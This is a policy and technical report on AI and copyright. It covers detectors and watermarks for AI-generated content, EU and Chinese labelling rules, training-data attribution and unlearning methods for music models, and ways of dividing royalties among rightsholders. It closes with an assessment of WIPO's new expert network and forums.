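In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar and colleagues, researchers at the streaming service Deezer, trained a classifier to distinguish human recordings from copies passed through the kind of software that music generators use to turn compressed data into sound. Because each recording and its copy contained the same music, the classifier could not rely on differences in style. It reached 99.8% accuracy, but the researchers warned that this was a poor guide to its performance in real use, where altered audio and unfamiliar generators could defeat it.

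AI-text detectors vary enormously in accuracy. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on AI versions from four models. The best commercial detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged almost none of the longer human passages, while the free one flagged roughly a third or more of human passages. General claims about whether AI detectors work are therefore of little use. The four models are now old, so even Pangram's result needs repeating.

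The table compares the three methods.

| | Signed record | Watermark | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cooperate | The AI's developer, editing software and websites | The AI's developer, who also controls the key | Nobody who made or shared the content |
| What it usually survives | Copying of the intact file | Lost metadata and light editing | Lost metadata and missing marks |
| What often defeats it | A screenshot or file conversion | Heavy rewriting or deliberate removal | A new generator or unusual processing |
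| How it can wrongly point to AI | A false entry or a stolen key | A copied mark or a chance match | Human work that resembles AI output |
| What a negative result means | Very little | Little, unless the likely generator marks everything | Some evidence, if error rates are low |

### How often a flag is right

How far to trust a detector's flags depends on both its error rates and how much of the material is AI-generated. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and two services each run it on 100,000 uploads. On the first service, 30% of uploads are AI-generated, so 700 of the 29,200 flags are wrong, or about 2%. On the second, a site for amateur choirs, 2% of uploads are AI-generated, so 980 of the 2,880 flags are wrong, or about 34%.

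| | 30% AI-generated | 2% AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated tracks | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| AI-generated tracks flagged | 28,500 | 1,900 |
| Human tracks | 70,000 | 98,000 |
| Human tracks flagged | 700 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 98% | About 66% |

On the choir site, a third of the flagged tracks are human, although the detector is exactly the same.

Catching more AI-generated tracks would barely help the choirs. Even if the detector caught all 2,000, only 67% of its flags would be right. If it caught no more than it does now but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human tracks, 95% of its flags would be right. A buyer comparing detectors for such a site should look first at the false alarm rate and ask what kind of music the seller measured it on, because a detector that does well on rock may do much worse on heavily processed electronic music.

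The services also need to know how many people their mistakes affect. Even where 98% of flags are right, 700 human tracks are wrongly flagged. That may be acceptable if the service only follows up a flag with a question to the artist, who can send early drafts or separate recordings of each instrument, but it is hard to defend if the service automatically stops paying royalties.

Published detection figures need similar care. Industry Folks reported that Deezer's detector flags about 75,000 tracks a day as fully AI-generated. That count includes any human-made tracks flagged by mistake and excludes AI-generated tracks the detector missed.

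### Labelling duties in the EU

The EU requires providers of generative AI systems that reach the market from 2 August 2026 to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the duty now covers both. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Material already in circulation before August needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so unmarked AI-generated content will remain on the internet for a long time.

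The law leaves the choice of technique open. The Commission's June 2026 Code of Practice, which is separate from the one on copyright, relies mainly on signed metadata and watermarks. Signatories normally have to use both for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. IPTC (2026) points out that C2PA is the only technology that meets the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code does not name it.

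Plain text needs only a watermark, and texts shorter than 200 tokens need none. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the threshold came out of discussions with major providers and equals roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Product reviews and social media posts will therefore often go unmarked.

Classifiers are optional under the Code because its drafters judged the technology not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Fingerprinting or logging a system's own outputs is also optional, and does not suffice alone. Signatories must offer free detectors for their marks, with a limited exception for heavy users of smaller providers' detectors. They must also show low error rates, but the Code gives no figure for "low".

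By 18 November 2026, 103 organizations had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. This is good coverage of the large developers, but checking a text of unknown origin with many companies' detectors raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose a journalist runs 100 companies' watermark detectors on an article, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one detector flags a human article is about 9.5%.

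Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can use a common method for sending queries to the right detector, label content with a public "signpost" showing which detector to use, or build a shared detection service. Unless someone has removed it, the signpost avoids most unnecessary checks and therefore most false alarms.

Whoever uses the AI system professionally has a separate duty to add visible labels. They have to disclose deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would seem authentic. They also have to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Code offers a standard icon with the letters "AI" and, for audio, normally a spoken notice at the start.

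The songwriter's track shows that one duty can apply without the other. The company that makes the singing model has to mark the vocals, but it can't control whether the mark survives her mix. She probably doesn't have to tell listeners that the voice is AI-generated, because it resembles no existing singer. If she had cloned a famous singer's voice, the track could count as a deepfake. Even then, an evidently artistic work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it, so a line in the credits might be enough.

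### Labelling duties in China

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU duty. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the rules. AI services must add visible or audible labels to material that might mislead the public. They must also add a label to each file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

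China gives online platforms a much larger role than the EU does. A platform has to check the metadata of the files that users upload, and its label for the public depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata contains no such label but the user declares the use of AI, the platform labels the file as possibly AI-generated.
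- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated content.

China therefore relies first on metadata, then on honest users, and finally on detection, including classifiers. The EU's Code only encourages platforms to preserve marks. The Chinese approach better addresses the problem in The Washington Post's test, where most platforms had the information but did not show it. Wording such as "suspected" also gives the public some idea of how strong the evidence is, though on a site with few AI-generated uploads, many of the suspected files could be human-made.

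The three Chinese labels show how certain the platform is that a work is AI-generated, but don't identify which parts of it are. If the songwriter uploaded her track to a Chinese platform, it would presumably get the same label as a song that a model had written, sung and mixed.

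## Tracing outputs to training works and paying for use

A label that identifies a track's vocals as AI-generated doesn't show which singers' recordings were used to train the model. Anyone who wants to pay those singers has to find out which recordings the developer used and then choose a way to divide the money. WIPO lists information about training content and the attribution of inputs as separate examples of AI infrastructure. Disclosure of training content is further along than attribution, at least in the EU.

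### Disclosing training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, partly to help rightsholders enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Developers must name the large public datasets they used, the crawlers they ran and the period in which they collected data. They must also list the top 10% of web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

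In the summary, a developer has to state whether it holds commercial licences and for which types of content, but it doesn't have to list the licensed works. It gives the size of its data only in bands, and the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

Suppose a developer scraped two million domains and therefore has to list 200,000 of them. The photographer whose heron picture ended up on a birdwatching blog may find the blog on the list if the crawler took a lot from it. Her own site, with a few dozen pictures, will probably be missing. A listing shows only that the crawler took something from the domain, so she still won't know whether the developer trained on her picture.

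There is a reasonable case for these limits. A full list could reveal a developer's methods to competitors, and few people could do much with several billion web addresses. A payment system needs the full list, but the list doesn't have to be public. A CMO could send the developer fingerprints of its members' recordings and receive the matches, and an auditor could check that the search covered everything. Someone would still need ownership data to turn the matches into payments.

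### The leave-one-out question

A list of training works doesn't show how much each one contributed to a particular output. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators Rights in the Age of AI* points out that when an unlicensed model composes a song from a text prompt, the song comes with no record of attribution. Training-data attribution tries to reconstruct that record. It usually starts by imagining retraining the model from scratch without one work and asking how much worse the new model would be at predicting the same output.

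Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, define the score of work i in this way:

score(i) = L(output, model trained without i) − L(output, full model)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts something. If the loss on a generated track is 2.00 with the full model and 2.03 with a model trained without the singer's song, her song scores 0.03. A score of zero means the song made no difference, and a negative score means the model predicts the track better when trained without it.

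Choi and colleagues at Sony AI trained their model on 115,000 tracks, so exact scores would take at least 115,000 further training runs, one per track. Even more would be needed in practice, because two runs on the same data differ slightly by chance and the effect of one song is usually tiny. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making attribution more efficient, describes a check of this kind on GPT2-small, a language model that is very small by current standards. To measure the effect of removing 50 training examples, the researchers trained one full model and 50 reduced ones, and repeated this 50 times, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

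### Three kinds of shortcut

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving a work out without retraining:

influence(i, output) = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

Here g is a gradient, a list of how much the loss on an item would change with a small change to each of the model's internal numbers. If the gradients for the song and the output point in similar directions, training on the song also lowered the loss on the output. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data, and the formula uses it to correct the comparison. A model with a billion internal numbers has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so nobody calculates it in full. Methods such as K-FAC and TRAK approximate it, and the simplest methods leave it out and compare the gradients directly.

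*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the mathematics also assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does in practice. The usual fixes make the formula computable, but it then estimates something slightly different from the effect of leaving a work out of training.

Choi and colleagues made the model unlearn the generated track, then measured which training tracks it had become worse at predicting. This requires unlearning once per output instead of once per training track. Unlearning took about 20 minutes on one high-end chip, and scoring all 115,000 tracks took about five hours on eight.

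Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) puts the cost of attribution at about $250 per generated track. A service that makes 10,000 tracks a day would spend $2.5 million a day, and more if its training set were larger. It could analyse a random sample instead, but even 1,000 tracks a month would cost $250,000.

Similarity search requires the least computation and works without access to the model. A separate neural network, called an encoder, converts each training track and the generated track into lists of numbers, and software ranks the training tracks by how close their lists are to the generated track's. The ranking depends heavily on which musical features the encoder captures. It measures resemblance, so it can't show that the model used a track.

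### How the estimates perform

Researchers test these methods in two main ways. They can delete the works that score highest, retrain the model, and see whether it gets worse at producing the output. They can also train a model on a few known works and check whether the method identifies them.

In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) used published results from a more thorough version of the deletion test. This version involves retraining a model on many random subsets of the data and checking whether the total score of the works in each subset predicts how the retrained model behaves. For a model that writes piano music, the correlations across four methods ranged from 0.089 for the plain comparison of gradients to 0.318 for TRAK, where 1 would be perfect. Large audio models take too long to train for anyone to run this test on them.

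*TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026) tests tracing on music generators whose sources are known in advance. Yu and Liu produced 648 versions of three generators, each trained further on one to six clips of a particular melody, instrument, musician or genre. These versions generated 95,456 samples, and a similarity search then had to find the right clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. The best encoder placed about 40% of the right clips in its top ten. Averaged over the encoders, the searches found 47% of the clips for instruments, 31% for musicians, 24% for melodies and 10% for genres. These are quite good results for a search among so many clips, but a royalty system that missed 69% of the right clips for a musician would be hard to defend. The task was also easier than the real one, because a handful of clips had just shaped each model. With six clips instead of three, the share found fell from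 31% to 21%.

Language models allow tighter control because researchers can invent facts that no model has seen. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model fictitious facts and varied the number of documents that stated each one. TRAK found the source about 90% of the time when one document stated the fact, but less than 10% of the sources when 50 did. Keyword search, a simpler method, did well throughout.

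The standard methods did poorly partly because they averaged the few words that held the important evidence with everything else in the document. The usual loss also gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently, even when those words contain the fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues changed the loss and counted only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate set of facts, they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 8% when they ranked documents with TRAK's usual scores and by 40% when they used the new loss. So some of today's poor results probably come from fixable mistakes.

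Sindlinger and colleagues tested real facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, on small models they had trained themselves. At most 35% of the ten sentences that a method ranked as most influential mentioned both halves of the fact. Many of the rest mentioned only Paris or only France. Some of these may still have helped the model, but a publisher would struggle to explain to an author why the royalty for a fact went to a sentence that never states it.

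Choi and colleagues adapted the reversed form of forgetting to music from earlier research on images. The earlier researchers checked the method by deleting the top-ranked pictures and retraining. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) develops the approach further for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture or sound step by step. Many other image methods rely on visual resemblance. *Content ARCs* (2025), a proposal for managing content rights, describes causal attribution across billions of items as an open research problem.

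### Resemblance and influence

A generated track can resemble a song that the developer never used, for instance because both follow a common chord progression. A training track can also influence outputs that don't resemble it. A model may learn what a snare drum sounds like from a thousand clean drum recordings, and this helps with nearly every pop song it generates, even if no listener could connect the song to any of the recordings.

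Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, measured how much this general influence contributes to the scores. They trained four music models further on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment against 480 generated tracks. Some segments scored highly for almost any output. This general influence accounted for 1.4% to 65% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model and the method. If royalties were based on the raw scores, the owners of those segments would receive payments for almost any output, whatever the user had asked for.

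The shared part contained some real signal. For two of the methods, the researchers deleted the 3,000 segments with the highest general scores and retrained the models, which then did worse on the outputs overall than after a random deletion. The owners of those segments therefore have a decent argument for being paid. It might make more sense to pay them a fixed amount for helping to build the model and keep royalties for influence on particular outputs. Engineers can separate the two parts but can't determine how much each is worth.

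Copyright infringement mostly depends on resemblance. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 ruling in a case brought by GEMA, the German CMO for music, against the AI music company Suno. The court held that copyright was infringed when the model had memorized protected works and reproduced them in its outputs. The judgment is not final. A similarity search suits a claim like this because the rightsholder has to show that the output contains the work, and an influence score would add little to that.

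### Two copies of one song

The leave-one-out definition has a flaw that better approximations would not fix. Suppose a training set contains two identical copies of the singer's song, one from her website and one from a fan's. The table gives invented losses on a generated track that borrows from the song.

| Training set | Loss on the generated track |
|---|---|
| Both copies | 2.00 |
| Without her copy | 2.01 |
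| Without the fan's copy | 2.01 |
| Without either copy | 2.50 |

Each copy of the song scores only 0.01, because the model can still learn the song from the other copy, but removing both raises the loss by 0.50. If the developer pays by individual scores, the singer earns almost nothing for a song the model relied on heavily. Live versions, covers and songs by artists who sound alike cause a milder form of the same problem.

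The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles this better. It adds the works one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. A copy that comes first lowers the loss by 0.49 and one that comes second lowers it by 0.01, so each copy gets 0.25 and the two add up to 0.50. But if the fan claims his copy as his own, he now collects half of the singer's money. The developer should use fingerprinting to merge the copies and find the owner before calculating scores. Merging also leaves fewer works to score, though exact Shapley values would still take far too many training runs.

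### Recording the inputs

A developer can avoid much of the estimation by building a system that records what it uses. A chatbot that looks up news articles while writing an answer can log each article. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at the music company Neutune, built a similar system for music. Users give it recordings instead of a text prompt, and it logs which recording guided each instrument.

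They then checked that the inputs shaped the music. When they replaced the recording that guided an instrument's sound, the output's similarity to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Unrelated recordings score about 0.66, so almost all of the resemblance had shifted to the new recording. The researchers also looked for copied music that was missing from the log. Their detector flagged 59 of 994 generated parts, and listeners judged that one of these substantially reproduced music whose owners were not in the log. The true number may be higher, because the detector can miss copies.

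The log is much firmer evidence than an influence score, and a signed provenance record could attach it to the file. But the log covers only the recordings that a user supplies, not the model's training data, which Neutune licensed separately.

### Dividing a million euros

Suppose an AI music service has €1,000,000 to share among three catalogues. A holds 60% of the training data, B holds 30% and C holds 10%. Their attribution scores are 40%, 30% and 30%. C's score may be higher than its share of the data because its music is unusual and the model has no substitute for it. The service also looks up recordings when it generates tracks, and it has logged 50,000 uses of A, 10,000 of B and 40,000 of C.

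| Way to divide the money | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal flat fee | €333,333 | €333,333 | €333,333 |
| Share of training data | €600,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Share of logged uses | €500,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| Share of attribution scores | €400,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |

C earns four times as much when paid by logged uses as when paid by its share of the training data, so the catalogues are unlikely to agree on a formula once they know their own figures. Whether €1,000,000 is the right total depends on bargaining and the law, not on any of these formulas.

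A flat fee costs little to administer and gives musicians a predictable income. The parties usually negotiate a different fee for each catalogue, but no fixed fee changes with what the service later earns from the music. Equal fees also give owners a reason to split their catalogues. If C's owners divide it between two companies, there are four fees of €250,000 and they collect two.

Paying by catalogue size requires only a count of files or hours, which an auditor can check, but it encourages padding. If C's owners triple its size with AI-generated filler, it holds 30 of 120 units and its payment rises from €100,000 to €250,000. The filler may also make the model worse. Setting a minimum standard for tracks and removing duplicates would help.

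Logged use reflects what customers want, and both sides can check the records. However, C's owners could run a script that requests their own music. With 20,000 fake uses, C would have 60,000 of 120,000 uses and receive €500,000. Streaming services already fight this kind of fraud, so tools exist to detect it. The developer can also cheat by leaving uses out of the log. A work that served only as training data earns nothing.

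Paying by attribution score comes closest to paying for contribution, and it rewards distinctive work that a count of files would undervalue. The main problem is the accuracy of the scores. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an audio model on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time. Two attribution methods matched the retraining results about equally well in how they ranked the catalogues, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Dividing each score by its method's total removes a difference that affects every catalogue equally, but no rescaling can reconcile the scores for several artists, which were positive under one method and negative under the other.

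Zhang and colleagues also worked out how far payment should depend on such scores:

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion, kept between 0 and 1

Informativeness measures how well the scores track the true contribution, and is normally between 0 and 1. Risk aversion measures how much a musician prefers a steady income. The royalty rate applies to the revenue that the scores assign to the catalogue, and a fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. With a risk aversion of 2, perfect scores would justify a royalty rate of 50%. The typical artist in the audio experiment would get a rate of about 2.4%, so nearly all of the payment should be a fixed fee. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. None of the 100 artists in a second experiment, on written music, had scores that precise.

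The formula assumes that somebody wants payments to reflect contributions. If the service cares only about profit, a fixed fee is always more profitable in this model, because musicians demand extra money to bear the risk of a noisy royalty. This may help explain why AI companies tend to offer flat fees.

Attribution scores can also be manipulated. Zhang and colleagues show that musicians who report their own scores gain by making them look steadier than they are, and no contract of this type can prevent it. If the service calculates the scores instead, it could choose the method that favours the catalogues it owns or pays least for. An outside auditor with access to the model would be better.

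The methods also have technical quirks that people could exploit. In Choi and colleagues' early settings, very short tracks repeatedly scored among the highest for unrelated music because of how the software handled the silence added to make them two minutes long. Sindlinger and colleagues found that fragments such as a place name and a date made up 22% of the top results for facts, and suspected that their scoring formula favoured short texts. A catalogue owner who knew of such a quirk could cut songs into pieces to raise their scores.

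### Deals since 2025

Flat payments remain common. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works before legal fees. The settlement covered past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Setting the same price for a bestseller and an obscure monograph is crude, but it meant nobody had to measure how much each work influenced the model's outputs.

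CMOs have generally asked for a share of revenue. In 2024, GEMA presented a licensing model under which AI music companies would pay 30% of their net income, with a minimum payment, and would also pay when people later use the generated music. STIM, the Swedish CMO for songwriters, launched a licence in September 2025 that combines an upfront payment for training with a share of revenue. According to STIM's announcement, the first licensee was the start-up Songfox, and the licence requires software from an outside company, Sureel, to trace outputs to works. STIM's licence uses attribution more directly than any of the other schemes. Given Zhang and colleagues' results, STIM's members should ask how well Sureel's scores agree with the results of retraining before much of their income depends on those scores.

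Universal Music Group settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music Group settled with Suno the following month. Under both deals, licensed services were due in 2026, but the announcements gave no formula for dividing the money among artists. In February 2026 Complete Music Update reported that there was still much debate about how the industry would handle data and royalties from such deals. It also warned that Sony's method scores individual tracks, so headlines about a song being 30% Beatles and 10% Queen went well beyond what the research had shown. Authors' groups have asked AIII to take up licensing models, and it could usefully start with a shared way of reporting these payments.

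Payment by logged use is most developed in news and search, where the AI system retrieves identifiable pages. In August 2025, the AI search company Perplexity announced a subscription called Comet Plus and promised publishers 80% of the revenue. The scheme counts visits by people, citations in search answers and actions by AI agents. In February 2026, Microsoft opened a marketplace where publishers set terms for the use of their content in AI answers and receive reports on that use. Yahoo's collective licence for AI search is another example. These schemes are easier to run than a royalty on training because each use leaves a record, but they offer little to a composer whose music a model learned from years ago.

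### Removing a work from a model

A rightsholder may prefer removal to payment. The only sure way to remove a work's influence is to delete every copy from the training data and retrain the model, which is far too expensive for each request. Unlearning is an attempt to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model.

*No Encore* (2025), a study of unlearning as an opt-out for music, tried two techniques on the music generator MusicGen. One reverses normal training so that the model gets worse at predicting the chosen tracks. The other trains the model on text prompts paired with the wrong music to break the link between them. Either technique can damage the model's other abilities if taken too far, so the researchers also measured how well it still made plausible music that fitted the prompt.

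Choi and colleagues limited the damage by discouraging changes to the model parameters that mattered most for the rest of the training data. They made the model forget 40 training tracks, one at a time. With the best settings, performance always dropped most on the track being forgotten, and a standard measure of the model's overall quality stayed the same. This shows that unlearning can target a single track, but the model may still retain much of it.

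Even complete removal may change less than a rightsholder expects. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one half, and trained a new model on the rest of Wikipedia. Accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, because a model can often guess an answer from related text. Similarly, after removing every recording by one singer, a music model could still imitate her fairly well if it was also trained on enough covers and similar artists. Unlearning also doesn't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

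## Who oversees the forum, and can it stay out of policy?

Many of the tools for AI and copyright depend on choices that engineers cannot make, such as whether a developer has to pay for training at all. WIPO believes experts can make progress on the tools while states argue about these choices. Its case goes roughly like this:

1. Any policy on AI and IP needs practical tools.
2. Experts can discuss the tools while the law is in dispute. A test of whether a watermark survives compression gives the same result whatever the law requires.
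3. States can then use what the experts find. WIPO expects this to lead to "more informed policy decisions".

This works well for measurements but less well when a tool needs a default way of treating people, because any default disadvantages someone.

Even a plain measurement can help one side. Developers often argue that licensing billions of works is impractical. If the network showed that a registry could find most owners cheaply, that argument would weaken. If it showed that nobody can reliably measure a song's influence on an AI-generated track, labels would find it harder to demand royalties based on influence. States are better off knowing either result. But members choose the topics and can guess which findings would help them.

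In its FAQs, WIPO describes a more careful version of the idea, in which AIII looks at how infrastructure can work under the "different policy choices" that states might make. The network could describe how a registry would operate in a country that requires licences for training and in one that lets owners opt out. This would be more work, but neither side could easily call it biased.

### Railways and music streaming

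Tang opened the launch by comparing AI to early railways. Their gauges (the distance between the rails) differed, so passengers and goods had to change trains where two networks met. Experts then found ways to connect the tracks, and rail travel became faster and more efficient. When music moved online, the industry had to build systems to carry metadata along the supply chain. Tang thinks AI now needs a similar effort.

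The history of railways is more complicated than this. Changing gauge was expensive, and each company preferred that its neighbour do it. Railways in the American South changed in 1886, largely by agreement among themselves. In Britain, engineers could explain the merits of each gauge but could not agree on who should switch. Parliament passed a law in 1846 that made one gauge the general rule for new passenger lines. The Great Western Railway, which had built wider track, did not finish converting until 1892.

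The comparison with streaming has a bigger gap, because Tang credited metadata and never mentioned licences. WIPO's press release came slightly closer, quoting him on "metadata and rights infrastructure". Moving music over the internet was already easy in 1999, when Napster let people swap files. Record companies sued Napster for offering their music without permission, and it shut down in 2001. Later services such as Spotify licensed the music they offered.

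AIII can't take licences for granted in the same way. Even if the network designs a perfect message for reporting which songs a developer trained on, developers need a reason to send it. One with a licence from a record label has a reason, since the contract probably requires some kind of report, but a developer that thinks the law allows training without permission doesn't, and its lawyers may well advise against sending it.

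Tang's comparison therefore fits the part of the market that already relies on licences, as in the recent deals between record labels and AI music services. AIII could be quite useful there.

### When a crawler finds no signal

When a crawler finds a photograph with no instruction about AI on the website, in the file or in any registry, it has to either copy the photograph or skip it.

Engineers can solve part of this problem by making sure that the crawler looks everywhere it should and can tell a missing instruction from one that failed to load. Researchers could also survey a sample of photographers who have set no signal to estimate how many would object to training.

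Suppose they find that, out of 10,000 such photographers, 2,000 would object and 8,000 would not mind. If crawlers copy by default, the 2,000 who object have to set a signal. At an hour each, that would take 2,000 hours, and anyone who never hears about the signal loses the choice. If crawlers skip by default, the 8,000 who would not mind have to act before a developer can use their pictures. Most have no reason to bother, so the developer loses the pictures or pays someone to ask.

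Better tools would reduce the burden of either default. If setting a signal took one minute instead of an hour, the 2,000 objectors would spend about 33 hours between them. But no tool can settle whether photographers or developers should bear the burden when an owner says nothing, and countries differ on this. Under the EU's mining exception, a developer with lawful access can generally copy a work if the owner has said nothing, while in a country that requires a licence for training, the developer would need to get one first.

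The most neutral design records that the owner has stated no preference and leaves the rest to the law. The IETF's draft vocabulary already does this by treating the preference as unknown. AIII could endorse this approach without taking sides.

However, the crawler has to do something with an unknown preference. Its developer could program it with a table of national rules, but somebody would have to decide whether the relevant country is where the photographer lives, where the server is or where the developer trains its model. Many developers would keep the software's default setting. If the network published a guideline recommending one setting, it would be making policy in practice, even if compliance were voluntary.

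### How much AI triggers a label

In its July 2026 factsheet, WIPO lists the identification and management of AI-generated outputs among the questions AIII is exploring. Suppose a distributor receives 1,000 tracks. AI played no part in 600 of them. In 250, it only removed background noise. In 100, it performed a whole role, such as the vocals or the drums, and in 50 it made everything. The distributor could label them under any of these rules:

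| A track gets a label if | Tracks labelled | Who might complain |
|---|---|---|
| AI changed it in any way | 400 | The 250 artists who only removed noise |
| AI performed at least one whole role | 150 | A singer whose only AI contribution is the drums |
| AI made the whole track | 50 | Listeners who take an AI voice for a human one |

Engineers can test how accurately a detector classifies tracks, and they can warn governments about rules that nobody could apply. For example, a legislator might propose a label for any track that is more than 50% AI-generated. The 50% could refer to minutes of sound, the number of instruments or the importance of each part. Even with an agreed measure, a detector that is often wrong by ten percentage points could not reliably tell whether a track at 45% needed the label. Warning a government about these problems before it drafts the law is probably the best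 example of what AIII can contribute.

Choosing between the rules is different, because each one burdens different people. If a track earns €1,000 a year and a label reduces this by 10%, labelling any use of AI would cost the 250 artists who used it to remove noise a total of €25,000 a year. Labelling only tracks made entirely by AI would cost these artists nothing, but listeners who want human singers would have to check for themselves. Measuring both effects would help, but it would not show how much lost income is acceptable to inform listeners.

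The network's work on a taxonomy comes close to policymaking. If the network labels both noise removal and AI vocals "AI-assisted", a country that adopts the taxonomy can't easily treat them differently. More detailed categories leave governments more choice, but artists then have longer forms to fill in.

### Where the policy questions are supposed to go

The natural place for such questions is the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR), where Member States negotiate international copyright rules, but it works slowly. South Centre's *Building Up a Balanced Global Intellectual Property System* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, dates the committee's work on broadcasting to 1998 and its work on copyright exceptions to 2004. In 2012 the General Assembly told the committee to work towards an international instrument on exceptions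 for libraries, archives, museums, education, research and people with disabilities other than those an existing treaty covers.

Delegates agree that broadcasters need protection from signal piracy but disagree about almost everything else. In April 2025 the European Union wanted broadcasters to have exclusive rights that covered internet transmissions. The United States wanted only a single right to authorize retransmission of live channels. The African Group refused to support a final treaty conference on broadcasting without parallel progress on exceptions, so a dispute on one subject can delay the other.

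According to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Breakthrough at SCCR48*, the committee agreed in May 2026 to its first text-based work on exceptions since 2018, meaning that states will discuss actual wording. Hackett (2026), in *Work on L&Es greenlighted at WIPO*, reported for EIFL, a library organization, that the chair would prepare a text for the December session covering preservation by cultural institutions, among other topics. WIPO reported that the chair would also revise the draft broadcasting treaty and set out options on three areas that need more discussion. The United States has since said that it opposes any text-based talks towards a binding instrument on exceptions, according to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO General Assembly Provides More Insight Into Way Forward on L&Es*.

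AI has had a much smaller place. The Secretariat held WIPO's *Information Session on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence (SCCR/48)* (2026) at the committee's invitation on 21 May, one day of a five-day meeting. The International Publishers Association reported that Latin American and Caribbean states asked for a study of legal approaches to AI and copyright, and for copyright in the digital environment to become a standing agenda item. A standing item would at least give states somewhere to discuss how crawlers should treat works whose rightsholders have stated no preference.

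At the committee's usual pace, though, they would be unlikely to agree on an answer for years, and in the meantime companies will set the defaults with or without AIII. That is a reason to watch the forum closely, but also a reason to have it, since a default several industries discussed is probably better than one a single company picked.

The other venue, described in WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* (2026), is a new yearly event on legal and policy issues across all IP rights. Tang had planned the first one for late September, but it took place on 9 and 10 November. According to Wang's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, Tang opened it by asking what the IP system should protect and encourage in the age of AI, how it could adapt faster, and how creators, AI developers and the public could arrive at effective licensing and payment.

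The sessions covered authorship and inventorship, AI training, the protection of human characteristics, and the administration of IP. Participants broadly agreed that AI challenges the usual ideas of an author and an inventor. The Global Forum is a place for discussion, so it can't make binding rules either. Tang also recommended metadata, watermarks and licensing models there as practical solutions. WIPO therefore discusses some of the same tools at both forums. This overlap is hard to avoid because questions about payment soon lead to questions about identifiers.

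### The four-part plan

The Global Forum and AIII are two of the four parts of Tang's plan, which he set out in a report to the July 2026 Assemblies, published by WIPO (2026). The third is a set of AI tools for national IP offices, starting with tools for examining trademark applications. WIPO is developing these and plans to test them with a few countries by mid-2027. The fourth is training, technical advice and help with legislation.

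WIPO's help with legislation could let AIII influence national law without negotiating anything. Suppose a small country asks WIPO to help it draft a law on AI and copyright, and the Secretariat sends the network's guide to opt-out signals. If the guide's default is for crawlers to copy when they find no signal, the drafters may write that default into the law, especially if they have no engineers of their own. A guide that set out both defaults, copying and not copying, with the likely drawbacks of each, would reduce this risk.

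### What states can see and change

The network's private members meet confidentially. States can speak at the public Annual Meeting, but they can't instruct the network or reject what it produces. They do approve WIPO's budget, and in July 2025 they approved the one for 2026 and 2027 at the same Assemblies where Tang announced AIII. But the agenda in WIPO's *General Report* (2025) had no separate item on the forum.

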